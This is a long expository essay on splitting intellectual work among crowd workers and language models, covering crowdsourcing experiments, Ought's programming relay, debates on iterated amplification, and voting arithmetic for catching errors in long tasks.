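Neither system shows how much context a worker should get, because each was built to provide one fixed amount. *Crowdlines* (Luther, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) tested several amounts on the same task. Crowd workers were given two syllabuses for an introductory psychology course, each with 25 topics, and asked to group related topics. Some workers saw both lists in full. Others saw less, down to one pair of topics at a time, which could require 625 separate questions. The versions also differed in how strictly the software controlled the order of work.

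A psychology professor and a postdoctoral researcher also did the task, to provide a standard for comparison. In the results below, a score of 1 would mean that a worker formed exactly the same groups as the expert.

| What the worker saw | Finished the task | Minutes | Match with professor | Match with postdoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lists, in any order | 63.4% | 19.8 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Both lists, one topic after another | 50.0% | 21.6 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
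| One topic from the first list, all of the second | 25.7% | 21.8 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| One pair at a time | 16.3% | 26.6 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The workers with the most context and the fewest rules were the fastest, the least likely to give up, and the closest to both experts, although Luther and colleagues had expected the third version to strike the best balance. The people who finished the pairwise version were probably unusually patient, which makes their low scores stronger evidence against that version. Database researchers had been using almost the same pairwise method.

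It is less clear how much of the improvement came from context, because the best and worst versions differ in both context and freedom. Only the second and third rows differ in context alone, and their quality differs by 0.03 measured against one expert and 0.05 against the other. Only the 0.05 gap is statistically significant. The tests also seem to treat each worker's 25 groupings as independent observations, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. But hiding most of one list halved the share of people who finished.

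The extra context in this experiment was also short. It consisted of two lists of 25 headings, with the details hidden until the worker pointed at one. Most people can scan that in a minute or two. Withholding a short overview from workers seems to have no benefit.

Luther and colleagues then needed to merge eight syllabuses, which was too much for one sitting. They tried a chain, in which workers added one syllabus at a time to a growing outline, and a tournament, in which workers merged the syllabuses in pairs, then merged the results, and so on. Both methods took seven workers and cost $14 per outline. The tournament, which had the same shape as the upward half of a context tree, took 88 minutes on average, compared with 182 for the chain. It also kept 70% of topics in each round, compared with 55% in the chain, and a topic from the first syllabus went through only three rounds instead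 of seven.

To test whether these outlines were useful, Luther and colleagues asked 115 people to plan a six-class psychology course in 20 minutes. Everyone could search the web. Some also got an outline from the tournament, some got one from the chain, and some got all eight original syllabuses in a single document. People with a tournament outline matched the most common topics best, with an average score of 0.41. Those with only web search scored 0.32, and those with the eight syllabuses did not score significantly higher, at 0.35. The syllabuses contained everything in the outlines and more, but 20 minutes was apparently too short to use them well.

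### When there is too much to read

Li, Manns and colleagues (2019), in *Dropping the Baton?*, gave crowds an exercise for intelligence analysts: fifteen invented reports, most of them about 400 words long, on a plot to set off a bomb. Ten reports held clues to the target, the New York Stock Exchange. The other five described similar crimes and were meant to mislead. Workers first decided which reports were relevant. Others then extracted the important facts, sorted them by possible target, chose the most likely target and wrote up the case. In different runs, each worker handled one, three or all of the items at a time.

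More context helped with the first step. Workers who saw one report at a time found seven of the ten relevant ones. They rejected two that mentioned the terrorists only by their aliases, because the report that revealed the aliases had gone to somebody else. They also rejected the report about the stock exchange, so workers on later steps were looking for an answer that was missing from the reports they received. Workers with three reports found nine of the ten, and workers with all fifteen found all ten.

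But the workers who saw all fifteen reports also accepted four of the five misleading ones, compared with two for those who saw the reports one at a time. One worker connected a phone call from the Netherlands, which was part of the plot, with Dutch passports from a different crime. Someone who reads only one report can't make that mistake, but can't find a true connection between reports either.

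Workers extracted facts less thoroughly the more they had to read. Those who took one report at a time wrote down 16 facts and used every relevant report they had. Those with three at a time wrote down 12 and ignored three relevant reports. Those with the whole pile wrote down seven and ignored five. None of the groups extracted anything about the stock exchange, so even those who had found the right report in the first step lost the answer in the second. Small pieces also carry a risk, since even an accurate quotation can mislead when taken out of context.

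This evidence is limited, because each arrangement ran only once and only three people judged the relevance of the whole pile. Two of those three gave meaningless explanations for their ratings, compared with one of the 45 people who saw a single report. Part of the difficulty probably came from writing the explanations rather than reading the reports, because the software required a separate explanation for each report.

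Still, the pattern makes sense. Workers need to compare reports to decide whether one matters, and to compare possible targets to choose between them. Copying facts out of a report requires close attention to that report, and the other fourteen are mostly a distraction. Li and colleagues recommend showing workers several documents at once for judging relevance, small, focused pieces for extraction, and all the candidates for the final choice. A supervisor who gave every checker the same background would waste some checkers' time and leave others without enough context. Background reading also leaves less time for the task, which matters when a person has only ten minutes.

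Another risk is that workers tend to believe context written by earlier workers. Li and colleagues told everyone that the material came from other workers, but most still accepted it as correct. Expert analysts usually check the original documents before relying on someone else's reading. In one case, a worker wrote that a terrorist named Cedric Whappadder was going to pick up a carpet, when he actually owned the carpet shop. Five workers later wrote up the case from the notes, and a second worker reviewed each version. Four versions repeated the mistake, and the fifth consisted only of the words "all terrorist attack attempt in April month".

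The writers could not have learned from the notes that Whappadder was not the customer, so carelessness doesn't fully explain the mistake. To find out, they would have needed the original report and the time to read it, and the division of labour was supposed to spare them that reading.

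## Passing unfinished work from one person to the next

CrowdForge and the Knowledge Accelerator gave each worker a small piece of work to finish. Some jobs are harder to divide this way, and a worker who runs out of time has to leave the job half done for someone else. In a handoff like this, the next worker has to understand the unfinished work and any notes before adding anything useful. If turns are short, that can take up most of the worker's time.

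### The relay experiment

From September to November 2018, Ought had programmers solve puzzles in relay. The idea came from Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers who proposed iterated amplification. One person works on a hard problem for ten minutes, then passes it to someone who has never seen it, and this continues until someone solves it. Shlegeris imagined that an early player might list some plausible approaches. Later players would each investigate one and write a summary, and another player would read the summaries and choose an approach. He didn't know how much slower this would be than ordinary programming, but he guessed that it would be impossible with ten-second turns and much easier with two-week turns.

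Ben Goldhaber built the software and ran the experiment. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems for programmers. In one of the simpler ones, the player has to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Solving a problem takes mathematical insight and a working program, and the website checks the final answer automatically. Players shared one document for notes and one editor for code. The organisers estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

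The 103 programmers who volunteered put in 48 hours of work and solved four of the 40 problems they started. Twenty-five of the 40 had chains of more than five people.

Some chains worked well. On a problem called Prize Strings, three players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer. Others came close. After 13 attempts at A Scoop of Blancmange, the answer was off by only one hundred-millionth, which Project Euler counts as wrong.

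The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for nearly seven hours in total. Their problem, Pandigital Step Numbers, was to count the numbers below a certain size that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one. The program kept a true-or-false flag for each digit to record whether a number contained it. One line wrongly set the flag for the number's first digit to false, and that line was still there when the last player finished.

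The players could learn from Project Euler that an answer was wrong, but not which line was responsible, and ten minutes was too little time to search a long program that other people had written. A programmer working alone could easily have made the same mistake, but would have known how the program worked and could have spent an hour looking for the problem.

### What helped the next player

The notes could be as hard to work from as the code. One participant sometimes opened a ten-page document that recorded everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, just reading the problem and the notes took the full ten minutes.

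The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a definite next step. One problem, for example, needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. A programmer can write such a test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem, so it is a self-contained subtask. Finding a bug usually isn't self-contained, because the programmer has to understand both the problem and the program.

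Players also marked up their notes with square brackets and strikethrough so the next person could quickly see what to read and what to skip. Ought found three other practices helpful: restating the problem in simpler terms, writing tests for parts of the program, and keeping a task list that separated good next steps from tasks that were still too vague. On a problem about sequences of primes, the document became so messy that some players spent their turns cleaning it up.

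All of these habits take some of a player's ten minutes to help someone else. Ought noticed that groups did better when people made small contributions and improved the next player's position, instead of trying to get as far as possible themselves. Players usually needed several attempts to get a feel for this. But 48 hours is only 288 ten-minute turns, fewer than three per volunteer, and a small group did much of the work, so most players probably left before they had learned how to play.

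### The arithmetic of a handoff

The cost of a handoff depends on how much of each turn goes on reading:

```
turns needed = minutes of work ÷ (minutes per turn − minutes of reading)
```

Suppose a problem needs 60 minutes of actual work and each turn lasts ten minutes. After rounding up to whole turns, the formula gives:

| Reading per turn | Left for work | Turns needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
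| None | 10 minutes | 6 | 1 hour |
| 2 minutes | 8 minutes | 8 | 1 hour 16 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 12 | 2 hours |
| 8 minutes | 2 minutes | 30 | 5 hours |
| 10 minutes | None | The work never ends | |

The number of turns needed rises slowly when each person spends a little time reading, then steeply as reading takes up most of the turn. The first two minutes of reading add only two turns, but going from five minutes to eight adds eighteen. Longer turns greatly reduce the total time. With 30 minutes each, eight minutes of reading leaves 22 for work, and three people can finish in 84 minutes instead of five hours.

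Reading time also tends to grow, because every player adds to the notes. Suppose the first player has nothing to read, and each turn adds one minute of reading for the next player. The first player does ten minutes of work, the second does nine, and the eleventh does none. Together they do 55 minutes of work, so they can never solve a problem that needs 60, however many more people join.

Tidying the notes can prevent this. In this example, the sixth player has five minutes left after reading. If that player spends them cutting the notes to one minute of reading, the team finishes in the ninth turn, even though the sixth player does no work on the problem itself. This is presumably why one group wrote in its document that some players should only organise information.

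Real chains are less regular than this. A good idea can save half an hour, and an unnoticed mistake can ruin everything built on it. The formula also assumes that one person's thinking can continue where another's stopped. Someone who has been thinking about a problem for nine minutes may be about to see the solution but have nothing useful to write down.

### What the result shows

Only four of the 40 problems were solved, but many of the chains were short, and in many cases the volunteers may have stopped too soon. The 288 turns average about seven per problem, or 72 minutes including reading, for problems that would take one person 20 to 90 minutes. Without the 41-player chain, the average is just over six turns. Fifteen problems had chains of five people or fewer, so they got at most 50 minutes each.

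Lack of skill may explain other failures. Ought acknowledged that some participants couldn't have solved these problems alone, and nobody rigorously compared the same people's results in relay and alone on similar problems. Goldhaber and Owain Evans, who advised on the project, concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient at such problems in relay. The 41-player chain is stronger evidence of a real difficulty, because it had enough time.

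John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, is much harsher. He thinks the relay failed as one should have expected, because humans are bad at dividing up intellectual work, as anyone who has worked at a company of more than a dozen people knows. A participant told him that the notes were mostly useless, that people kept repeating work, and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in a single turn.

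The players on Prize Strings built on each other's work, so not all four successes happened like this. But any that did would be no evidence that passing on work helps, which is a good reason not to count every solved problem as a success for the relay.

*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) gives a more general reason for pessimism. People who delegate thinking they couldn't do themselves often don't know what to ask for, and may not recognise a bad result. The first relay player was in a similar position, having to plan other people's work on a problem after reading it for a few minutes. The players at least learned from Project Euler when an answer was wrong, whereas a client who never finds out that the work is bad has no reason to try again.

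In the discussion under the essay, one person replied that a very capable AI system wouldn't need people to divide the problem. It could search many ways of splitting up an argument for one in which a person can judge each step in a single sitting. Such a split may not always exist, but the relay is weak evidence against its existence, because the players had to find the split themselves and build the solution as well.

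### Can a small trial refute a very large tree?

Others reply that the relay was far too small. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, predicted before anyone played that ten-minute turns would go badly. For one hard puzzle about cube numbers, he expected a slowdown of more than 50 times, which would mean about 1,500 players. He was more optimistic about easier problems and, later, about 30-minute turns. Shah had expected the relay to go badly and still thought large-scale decomposition might work, so the poor result gave him little reason to change his mind.

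In iterated amplification, a model repeatedly learns from a person helped by copies of it. If each worker can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds could in theory approximate an organisation of 2^100 workers, or about a million trillion trillion. Such an organisation might use strategies that a chain of seven volunteers could not.

Its members could also be copies of one model. Developers could then work out a good procedure once for every copy to follow, whereas human organisations have to teach their procedures to each new employee. Relay players each had to learn from scratch how to leave useful notes. Wentworth accepts the argument about copies, but he isn't persuaded by the argument from size. Organisations generally seem to get worse as they grow, and one could defend almost any failed idea by suggesting that it might work on an enormous scale.

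Wentworth is right that size alone is a weak defence, because iterated amplification stalls unless even its early, small teams give better answers than one member could. By that standard, though, the relay should be compared with one person working for ten minutes, not a programmer with a free afternoon. Most of these problems were too hard for one person to solve in ten minutes, so even four solutions might be an improvement. The relay experiment didn't test this, because it had no control in which equally large groups tried the same problems, with each person working for ten minutes without seeing anyone else's attempt. If those groups had also solved four, the handoffs would have added nothing.

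### Working in turn and working alone

Little, Chilton and colleagues (2010) did make this comparison in *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes*, though with much easier tasks. They had some Mechanical Turk workers build on what earlier workers had produced, while an equal number worked without seeing anyone else's work.

In the first task, six workers took turns describing a photograph in up to 500 characters, and six others described it alone. After each new attempt in the first group, five voters compared it with the best description so far, and the next worker received the winner. Similar votes picked the best description from the people who worked alone. Across 30 photographs, the final descriptions written in turn got an average rating of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.4 for the best ones written alone.

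The advantage probably came from length. Descriptions written in turn averaged 336 characters and the others 241, and raters preferred longer ones. Once Little and colleagues accounted for length, the difference in ratings disappeared. About one worker in six seemed to ignore the existing description and start again, like the relay player in Wentworth's story. But reading 300 characters takes only a few seconds, so these workers lost much less time to reading than the relay players did.

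The second task was to invent names for six imaginary companies. Names from workers who saw earlier suggestions were rated slightly higher on average (6.4 versus 6.2), and those from the last workers in line reached 6.7. But for four of the six companies, the best name came from someone working alone. Seeing earlier ideas made people's suggestions more alike. When the first worker put "chat" in all five names for an online chat company, the next two workers put it in all of theirs.

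The third task, reading passages of heavily blurred text, had right answers. Sixteen people under each condition tried it, and the software chose the most common guess for each word. The chosen guesses were right for 65% of words when people worked in turn and 62% when they worked alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If a word had counted as right whenever anyone guessed it correctly, the people working alone would have been slightly ahead, at 76% to 71%.

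One passage began "Please do not touch anything in this house." Early workers read the first words as "Please do ask", and their other guesses also made some sense. Later workers kept most of these guesses and filled in the gaps, so after 16 people only 30% of the words were right. The text was readable, since several people working alone read the whole passage almost perfectly. But people who saw the earlier wrong guesses apparently found it hard to read the words any other way. One worker complained of this on a different passage.

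Something similar may have happened in the 41-player relay, where each new player started from a program that looked mostly right. Separate attempts would have given the group more chances to avoid the bug. Four chains of about ten players would have used no more player time in total, although each chain would have had only 100 minutes. When a website can check a puzzle's answer, one correct attempt is enough, so variety among the attempts matters more than their average quality.

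We can't tell from these results whether the relay's handoffs helped, because one person could do any of the three tasks in a few minutes. Little and colleagues had hoped that the blurred text would be too hard for any one person, but it wasn't. Separate attempts are a good alternative to a chain when each person has enough time to finish. If everyone runs out of time at the same early stage, separate attempts produce only similar beginnings.

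People can also work at the same time on parts that depend on each other. *Effects of simultaneous and sequential work structures on distributed collaborative interdependent tasks* (André, Kraut and Kittur, 2014) compares this arrangement with working in sequence. In a programming relay, it would let programmers answer questions about their code while others were using it. But someone who arrived after the programmer had left would again have to work from the notes.

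Little and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by starting several chains separately, then continuing with the best one. This would limit the damage from an early mistake, as long as somebody can tell which chain is best. Voters can compare two descriptions of a photograph in under a minute, but to compare four half-finished programs they would have to read and understand all four, which is even more reading than the relay players had to do.

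## Tasks whose parts depend on one another

In a programming relay, only one person works at a time. In many jobs several people work on different parts at once, and a decision about one part can change what the others need to do. The sociologist James Thompson distinguished three kinds of interdependence in 1967:

| Kind | Example | What workers need from each other |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Labelling photographs | Nothing, because each label is a separate contribution |
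| Sequential | Transcribing a recording, then checking the transcript | The checker needs the transcript, but the transcriber can finish without the checker |
| Reciprocal | Designing a product | Each designer's decisions depend on the other designers' decisions |

Suppose three people are designing a bicycle lamp. One chooses a battery, and another designs a slim case to fit it. The third then finds that riders need a brighter bulb, which would drain that battery in an hour. A bigger battery would last long enough but wouldn't fit the case. The case designer made no mistake but has to start again because the bulb changed.

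With reciprocal interdependence, people have to revise each other's work even when everyone has done their own part correctly. Labeling photographs doesn't require this, since a picture of a cat needs the same label whatever the other pictures show. In transcription, a checker may send a transcript back, but only if the transcriber made a mistake.

One way to avoid these revisions is to settle the shared decisions first. Once someone has fixed the size of the case, the capacity of the battery and the power of the bulb, three strangers can design the parts separately. But whoever fixes those figures has to know enough about lamps to choose ones that work together, and choosing them is already much of the design work.

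### From labelling galaxies to writing a paper

In the astronomy project Galaxy Zoo, volunteers classify photographs of galaxies by shape. This is pooled work, and it has gone very well. In 2013 the organisers also invited volunteers to help write a scientific paper about galaxies that have stopped forming stars. Crowston, Mitchell and Østerlund describe the effort in *Coordinating Advanced Crowd Work*.

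The volunteers finished classifying the galaxies by the end of August. They then had to agree on a data set to analyse, a step missing from the plan. The software gave each galaxy its most common label. If three people saw a merger with another galaxy, six saw debris, two saw both and seven saw neither, the label would be "neither", even though 11 of the 18 had seen something interesting. The project changed the rule after volunteers objected. But the repeated revisions made volunteers doubt the data, and they never agreed on which galaxies to include. The lead scientist then became unavailable for some time. Nobody began the paper because the group had not settled on a final analysis.

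Crowston and colleagues had expected the writing to cause the most trouble. The introduction of a paper raises a question that the analysis has to answer, so people can't write the two parts independently. Instead the project failed at the analysis, which could in principle have been divided among the volunteers. The volunteers had the skills to analyse data but didn't know which results would be worth publishing. They might have finished with more guidance, so the lead scientist's absence makes it hard to tell how much of the failure came from the task itself.

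### Planning a trip with Mobi

The parts of a day trip also depend on each other, because two hours in a museum leave two hours less for everything else. *Human Computation Tasks with Global Constraints* (Zhang, Law and colleagues, 2012) presented Mobi, a system that crowds use to plan such trips. A global constraint is a requirement on the whole result, such as getting home by nine, so nobody can check it by looking at one activity.

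Mobi shows every worker the whole itinerary, a map and all the ideas so far, and lets them add, remove or reorder anything, instead of assigning each worker a part of the plan. The traveller describes the trip in ordinary language and adds numerical requirements, such as exactly one lunch or at least two hours of "cool artsy things". Whoever suggests an activity also enters how long it takes and which of the traveller's categories it belongs to, so the software can add up the hours in each category without having to classify the activities itself. After every change, it lists the requirements that the plan doesn't meet and suggests fixes, such as adding a lunch.

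Zhang and colleagues tested this list with trips to eight American cities. Workers on Mechanical Turk planned each trip twice, once with the list and once without it, and earned 15 cents for each contribution. Plans made with the list first met all the traveller's numerical requirements after an average of 16.5 contributions, compared with 39.5 without it. The true difference is probably larger, because some plans made without the list never met the requirements, and the researchers could count only the contributions made before those trials ended.

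The two Chicago plans show how the list helped. In both, a worker's change broke a requirement that the plan had met. The worker who had the list kept editing until the plan met every requirement again, but in the plan made without the list, the problem remained for a long time. Workers could see the whole plan either way, but apparently few of them checked it against every requirement.

Both versions showed the whole plan, so the experiment measures only the benefit of the list. We don't know how a crowd would have done if each worker had planned only a part of the day, such as one hour. Showing the whole plan was also easy, because the four itineraries that Zhang and colleagues describe in detail had only 10 to 13 activities each. A worker could take in a plan that short almost at a glance, but not a 300-page report.

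Ten people who were planning real trips then tried Mobi. They all thought their itinerary met most or all of the requirements they had given, and they rated the activities 4 out of 5 on average. Several of their complaints were about things they had not thought to mention. One traveller found the day far too full, and another was too young for an activity that involved wine. When Zhang and colleagues added two travellers' complaints to the list, workers fixed the problems within a few contributions. So workers could meet a requirement once it was on the list, but someone first had to realise it was missing.

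### Web developers with a fixed plan

Product design seems a poor fit for a fixed workflow, but a workflow can include time for revision. In 2014 Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues, in *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, tried this with freelancers from an online marketplace. Their workflow for a web app had six steps:

1. A designer draws a rough version of the screens.
2. A usability researcher looks for problems.
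3. The designer revises the screens.
4. A developer builds the app.
5. The researcher tests it with users.
6. The developer revises it.

The researchers compared this workflow with letting freelancers organise themselves. They randomly assigned 22 people to six teams and asked each team to turn a sketch into a simple party-planning app. Three teams followed the workflow, while the other three had the same chat and shared folder but made their own plan.

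All six apps were good enough, but the teams with a workflow averaged about 13 hours of work, and the self-organised teams nearly 24. People in the self-organised teams sometimes invented work while they waited for a colleague. These teams also revised their work less and skipped useful steps such as testing the finished software.

The slowest team with a workflow needed slightly fewer hours than the fastest team without one. There are 20 ways to split six teams into two groups of three, so if the workflow made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in 20. That is reasonable evidence from such a small experiment. But an experienced developer would meet few surprises in building a simple party-planning app, and the researchers knew in advance which steps it would need.

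Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, were less optimistic. They studied 22 workers in six web-development teams, using chat logs, surveys, activity records and the work they produced. The workflow helped people coordinate, but it often stopped them from changing the plan when they needed to.

According to notes on the study from 1cademy (2021), a collaborative note-taking site, when someone dropped out, everyone later in the sequence had to wait for a replacement. People also communicated too little while they worked, so early design decisions were more likely to cause problems in later steps. 1cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* (2021) reports that workers sometimes saw a better approach but couldn't switch to it. Because each person could complete a step alone, people tended to think about their own step rather than the product.

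Retelny and colleagues conclude from this that fixed workflows may never be able to handle complex work. Earlier research on organisations holds that sufficiently complex work always requires changes that nobody can foresee, and fixed workflows don't allow such changes.

Six teams are not enough to establish this. They all did web development, and other complex jobs may need fewer changes of plan. The claim that complex work always needs unforeseen changes comes from the earlier research, not from these teams. The 2014 experiment also had 22 workers in six web-development teams, so the two papers may well describe the same people. If so, the later paper is a closer look at one small experiment, not a second one.

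A fixed workflow also blocks changes of plan almost by definition. The practical question is how much freedom people need to change it. 1cademy's *Supporting Adaptation in Existing Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2021) proposes fairly modest remedies. Workers could press a panic button when a subtask needed redesigning, or return work to an earlier step, and a project manager would deal with these requests. This would leave most of the workflow in place, but someone who understood the whole job would have to be available throughout.

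### Crowds that can change the plan

Some of the same researchers built a system that gave crowds much more freedom. In *Flash Organizations* (2017), Valentine, Retelny and colleagues report that they first tried fixed workflows on open-ended projects, but the teams kept failing because nobody could fully divide the work in advance. They modelled their alternative on film crews, whose members can work together without having met because they know what a director or a sound engineer does.

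A flash organisation has a leader, team leads and workers, each with a defined role. Anyone who wants to change the chart of roles and tasks edits a copy and sends it to the person one level up. If that person approves, the software updates the chart and hires anyone the new version requires. Hiring took about 14 minutes on average. New workers then spent up to five minutes learning what the organisation was for and how their task connected to others.

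Three outside leaders each got a budget and six weeks:

| Organisation | What it built | Cost | Changes to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMS Trauma Report | An app with which ambulance crews send patients' details ahead to the hospital | $46,191 | 335 |
| True Story | A storytelling card game and a mobile app to go with it | $6,650 | 113 |
| Enterprise Workshop Planning Portal | A website on which a consulting firm plans workshops for clients | $36,604 | 118 |

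Altogether, 93 workers put in 3,261 hours. Each organisation made a median of four changes a day, including new tasks, new roles and extra time. For example, user testing showed that the ambulance app needed a redesign for severely injured patients, so the team leads added 15 tasks. The makers of the card game hired 12 poets to write a short poem for each card, then decided that the poems should have a consistent tone and hired another poet to review them all. A workflow could have included that review only if someone had expected to need it.

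Team leads made 68% of the changes, leaders 22% and ordinary workers 9%, according to the figures for each organisation. The paper's summary swaps the figures for leaders and workers. In the ambulance organisation, which made the most changes, ordinary workers made none. So these projects mainly show the value of letting team leads change the plan.

Three expert reviewers found that each product met its goal and was of at least average quality. The study had no comparison group, so we don't know whether an ordinary contractor would have done as well for the same money. Teams were free to change the plan, including by aiming lower. When the workshop website was in danger of missing its deadline and budget, its teams settled for a less ambitious version. Some workers would have preferred more careful planning and fewer changes.

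These conditions also differ greatly from those of factored cognition. The workers were skilled freelancers who could talk to each other, and half of their tasks took more than three hours. Leaders could have hired a new person for every task, but they rehired people who already knew the project.

### One function at a time

Programmers stop one part of a job from affecting all the others by dividing a program into functions, each of which takes certain inputs and returns an output. To use a function, a programmer needs its description but doesn't have to read its code.

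*Microtask Programming* (LaToza, Towne and colleagues, 2014) describes CrowdCode, a system that let people write a program without seeing more than one function at a time. A worker might write part of a function, list cases to test it on, or fix it when it failed a test. Workers who wanted another function to do part of the job briefly described what they needed, and someone else found or wrote that function.

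Functions still depend on each other. Suppose one function works out a delivery's cost from the parcel's weight, and the person writing it realises that it also needs the destination. Every function that uses it now supplies too little information. CrowdCode records which functions use which, so it creates a new subtask for each one that needs updating, and for the tests. The people doing these subtasks revise work that was correct before the change, but none of them has to understand the whole program. Only one person can work on a function at a time, which prevents conflicting edits.

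In a small trial, 12 people completed 265 subtasks in just over 14 hours of combined work, or about three minutes per subtask. They wrote 480 lines of code in 16 functions, along with 61 tests. These subtasks were much shorter than the turns in Ought's relay, but CrowdCode's workers had only one function to understand. LaToza and colleagues tested whether the method was feasible and did not compare it with one person writing the same code.

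The method also depended on decisions that the crowd did not make. The person requesting the program had to describe its main functions and define the types of data. CrowdCode did not support design tasks, and its functions could not change shared data or display anything on a screen. A function could therefore affect the rest of the program only through its output, which greatly reduced interdependence. Other projects that used this way of programming have found that workers still need to coordinate design decisions that affect many functions.

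Finding bugs was another problem. LaToza and colleagues first had workers search for a bug across several functions at once, but other people kept changing those functions during the search, so it was hard to tell whether anyone had found the bug. They then had workers debug one function at a time, using tests to find the errors. This works for a function that returns the wrong number, but it doesn't help if every function matches its description and the descriptions together don't specify the program the client wanted.

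### What makes a task resist decomposition

Size alone doesn't make a task hard to divide, since volunteers can label a million galaxies as easily as a thousand. These studies suggest that four other properties matter more:

- A decision about one part can spoil correct work on another, and nobody knows enough to settle the shared decisions in advance.
- The result has to meet requirements as a whole that software can't check. Mobi could count lunches but couldn't notice that a day would be exhausting.
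- People discover what needs doing only by starting the work, as when users tried the ambulance app.
- The workers can't tell whether a piece will be useful, like the Galaxy Zoo volunteers who didn't know which analyses were worth publishing.

A task with one of these properties may still be manageable. Trip planning has the second, but a worker who can see the whole itinerary can notice that it is too full. Such a task is probably much harder when the whole is also too large for anyone to look at. This is a guess, because most of these studies were designed only to show that a method could work, and none varied the properties one at a time.

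Checking finished work avoids part of the problem. Nobody redesigns the bicycle lamp while inspectors are examining it, so one inspector's findings don't force another to start again. But the parts still have to fit together. In the report on the closed bridge, the safe load on one page might be calculated assuming that lorries cross one at a time, while the traffic plan on another page allows lorries in both lanes. Two checkers could each correctly approve their own page, and nobody would notice the mistake unless someone's subtask was to compare the two.

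## Combining results and catching errors

Even when the parts of a job fit together, a long job gives workers many chances to make a mistake. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps, workers get each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting every step right is 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000. Even workers who got each step right 99.9% of the time would fail at almost two out of three jobs.

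Few requesters can find workers that accurate. Instead, they use redundancy, giving the same subtask to several workers and choosing or combining their answers.

### The arithmetic of voting

One voting rule is to keep asking new workers to do a step until one answer leads every other by *k* votes. If *k* is 3, three workers are enough when they all agree. If one disagrees, voting continues until an answer leads by three, for example 4 to 1.

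Suppose each worker gives the right answer with probability *p*, and everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer. The chance that the right answer wins is then:

```
1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)
```

This is because swapping the right and wrong votes in any sequence where the right answer wins gives a sequence where the wrong answer wins. The original sequence has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the swapped one. With *p* at 0.99 and *k* at 3, the odds in favour of the right answer are 99 × 99 × 99, or about 970,000 to 1.

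The chance of getting through all 1,000 steps therefore rises very quickly with *k*:

| Lead required (*k*) | Workers right 99% of the time | Workers right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 2 | 90% | 0.0005% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 25% |
| 4 | Over 99.99% | 86% |

Accurate workers can settle a step with few votes. At 99% accuracy and a lead of three, a step takes just over three votes on average. If workers are right only 60% of the time, a 90% chance of finishing the job requires a lead of 23, and each step takes about 115 votes.

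Workers have to vote at every step. If each worker did the whole job alone and they voted only on the finished results, nearly all the results would be wrong, and hardly any two would match. So splitting a job can make errors much easier to catch even when it doesn't make the steps easier to do.

### Mistakes that workers share

The formula assumes that workers are equally reliable at every step. Suppose instead that each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one that most workers get wrong. About 63% of 1,000-step jobs then contain at least one such step (1 − 0.999^1000), and voting on that step usually selects a wrong answer. If only 40% of workers would get the step right, the right answer wins 40% of the time with a single worker, 23% of the time when the winner must lead by three votes, and 2% of the time when it must lead by ten. The requester sees workers agree on the winning answer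 whether it is right or wrong.

A majority vote can still work when workers' errors share a cause. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that if the shared cause makes workers less accurate but still leaves most of them right, a large enough vote almost always gives the right answer. But if it sometimes leaves most workers wrong, adding workers can't bring the error rate below the chance of that happening. Correlation between voters also makes extra votes less useful. At a correlation of 0.1, the result of a thousand votes is only about as steady as that of ten independent ones.

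Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one. I suspect part of the gap came from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones, but the 87% figure is hard to explain without shared misconceptions.

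Mixing models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors if they share a developer or base architecture, but also if they are individually accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judge other models' answers, judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one.

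Asking one model repeatedly can be even less useful. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used models to emulate individual voters, and for more than 99% of the voters, Claude cast the same vote in all five runs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends using a small set of trusted answers to choose how to combine the judges' votes. This is sensible, but the supervisor must already know the answers to some questions.

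### A million steps without an error

The clearest success for voting at every step was on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models working alone had usually failed beyond five or six disks, or about 60 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues got a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, through the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025).

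They made each move a separate subtask. For every vote, the model received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the position of every disk, and returned the next move and the new position. An answer had to lead by three votes to be accepted. The software threw out responses that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were often a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Responses above about 700 tokens (short chunks of text) were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

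This was possible partly because the strategy in the prompt fully determined each move, so nobody had to work out the steps. The strategy was to move the smallest disk clockwise on every other turn and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short computer program could do the same, but they wanted to test whether models could carry out a plan rather than devise one.

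The disks' positions also contained everything the next worker needed, so move 900,000 took no more reading than move 9. In Ought's relay, players had longer notes to read as their work went on.

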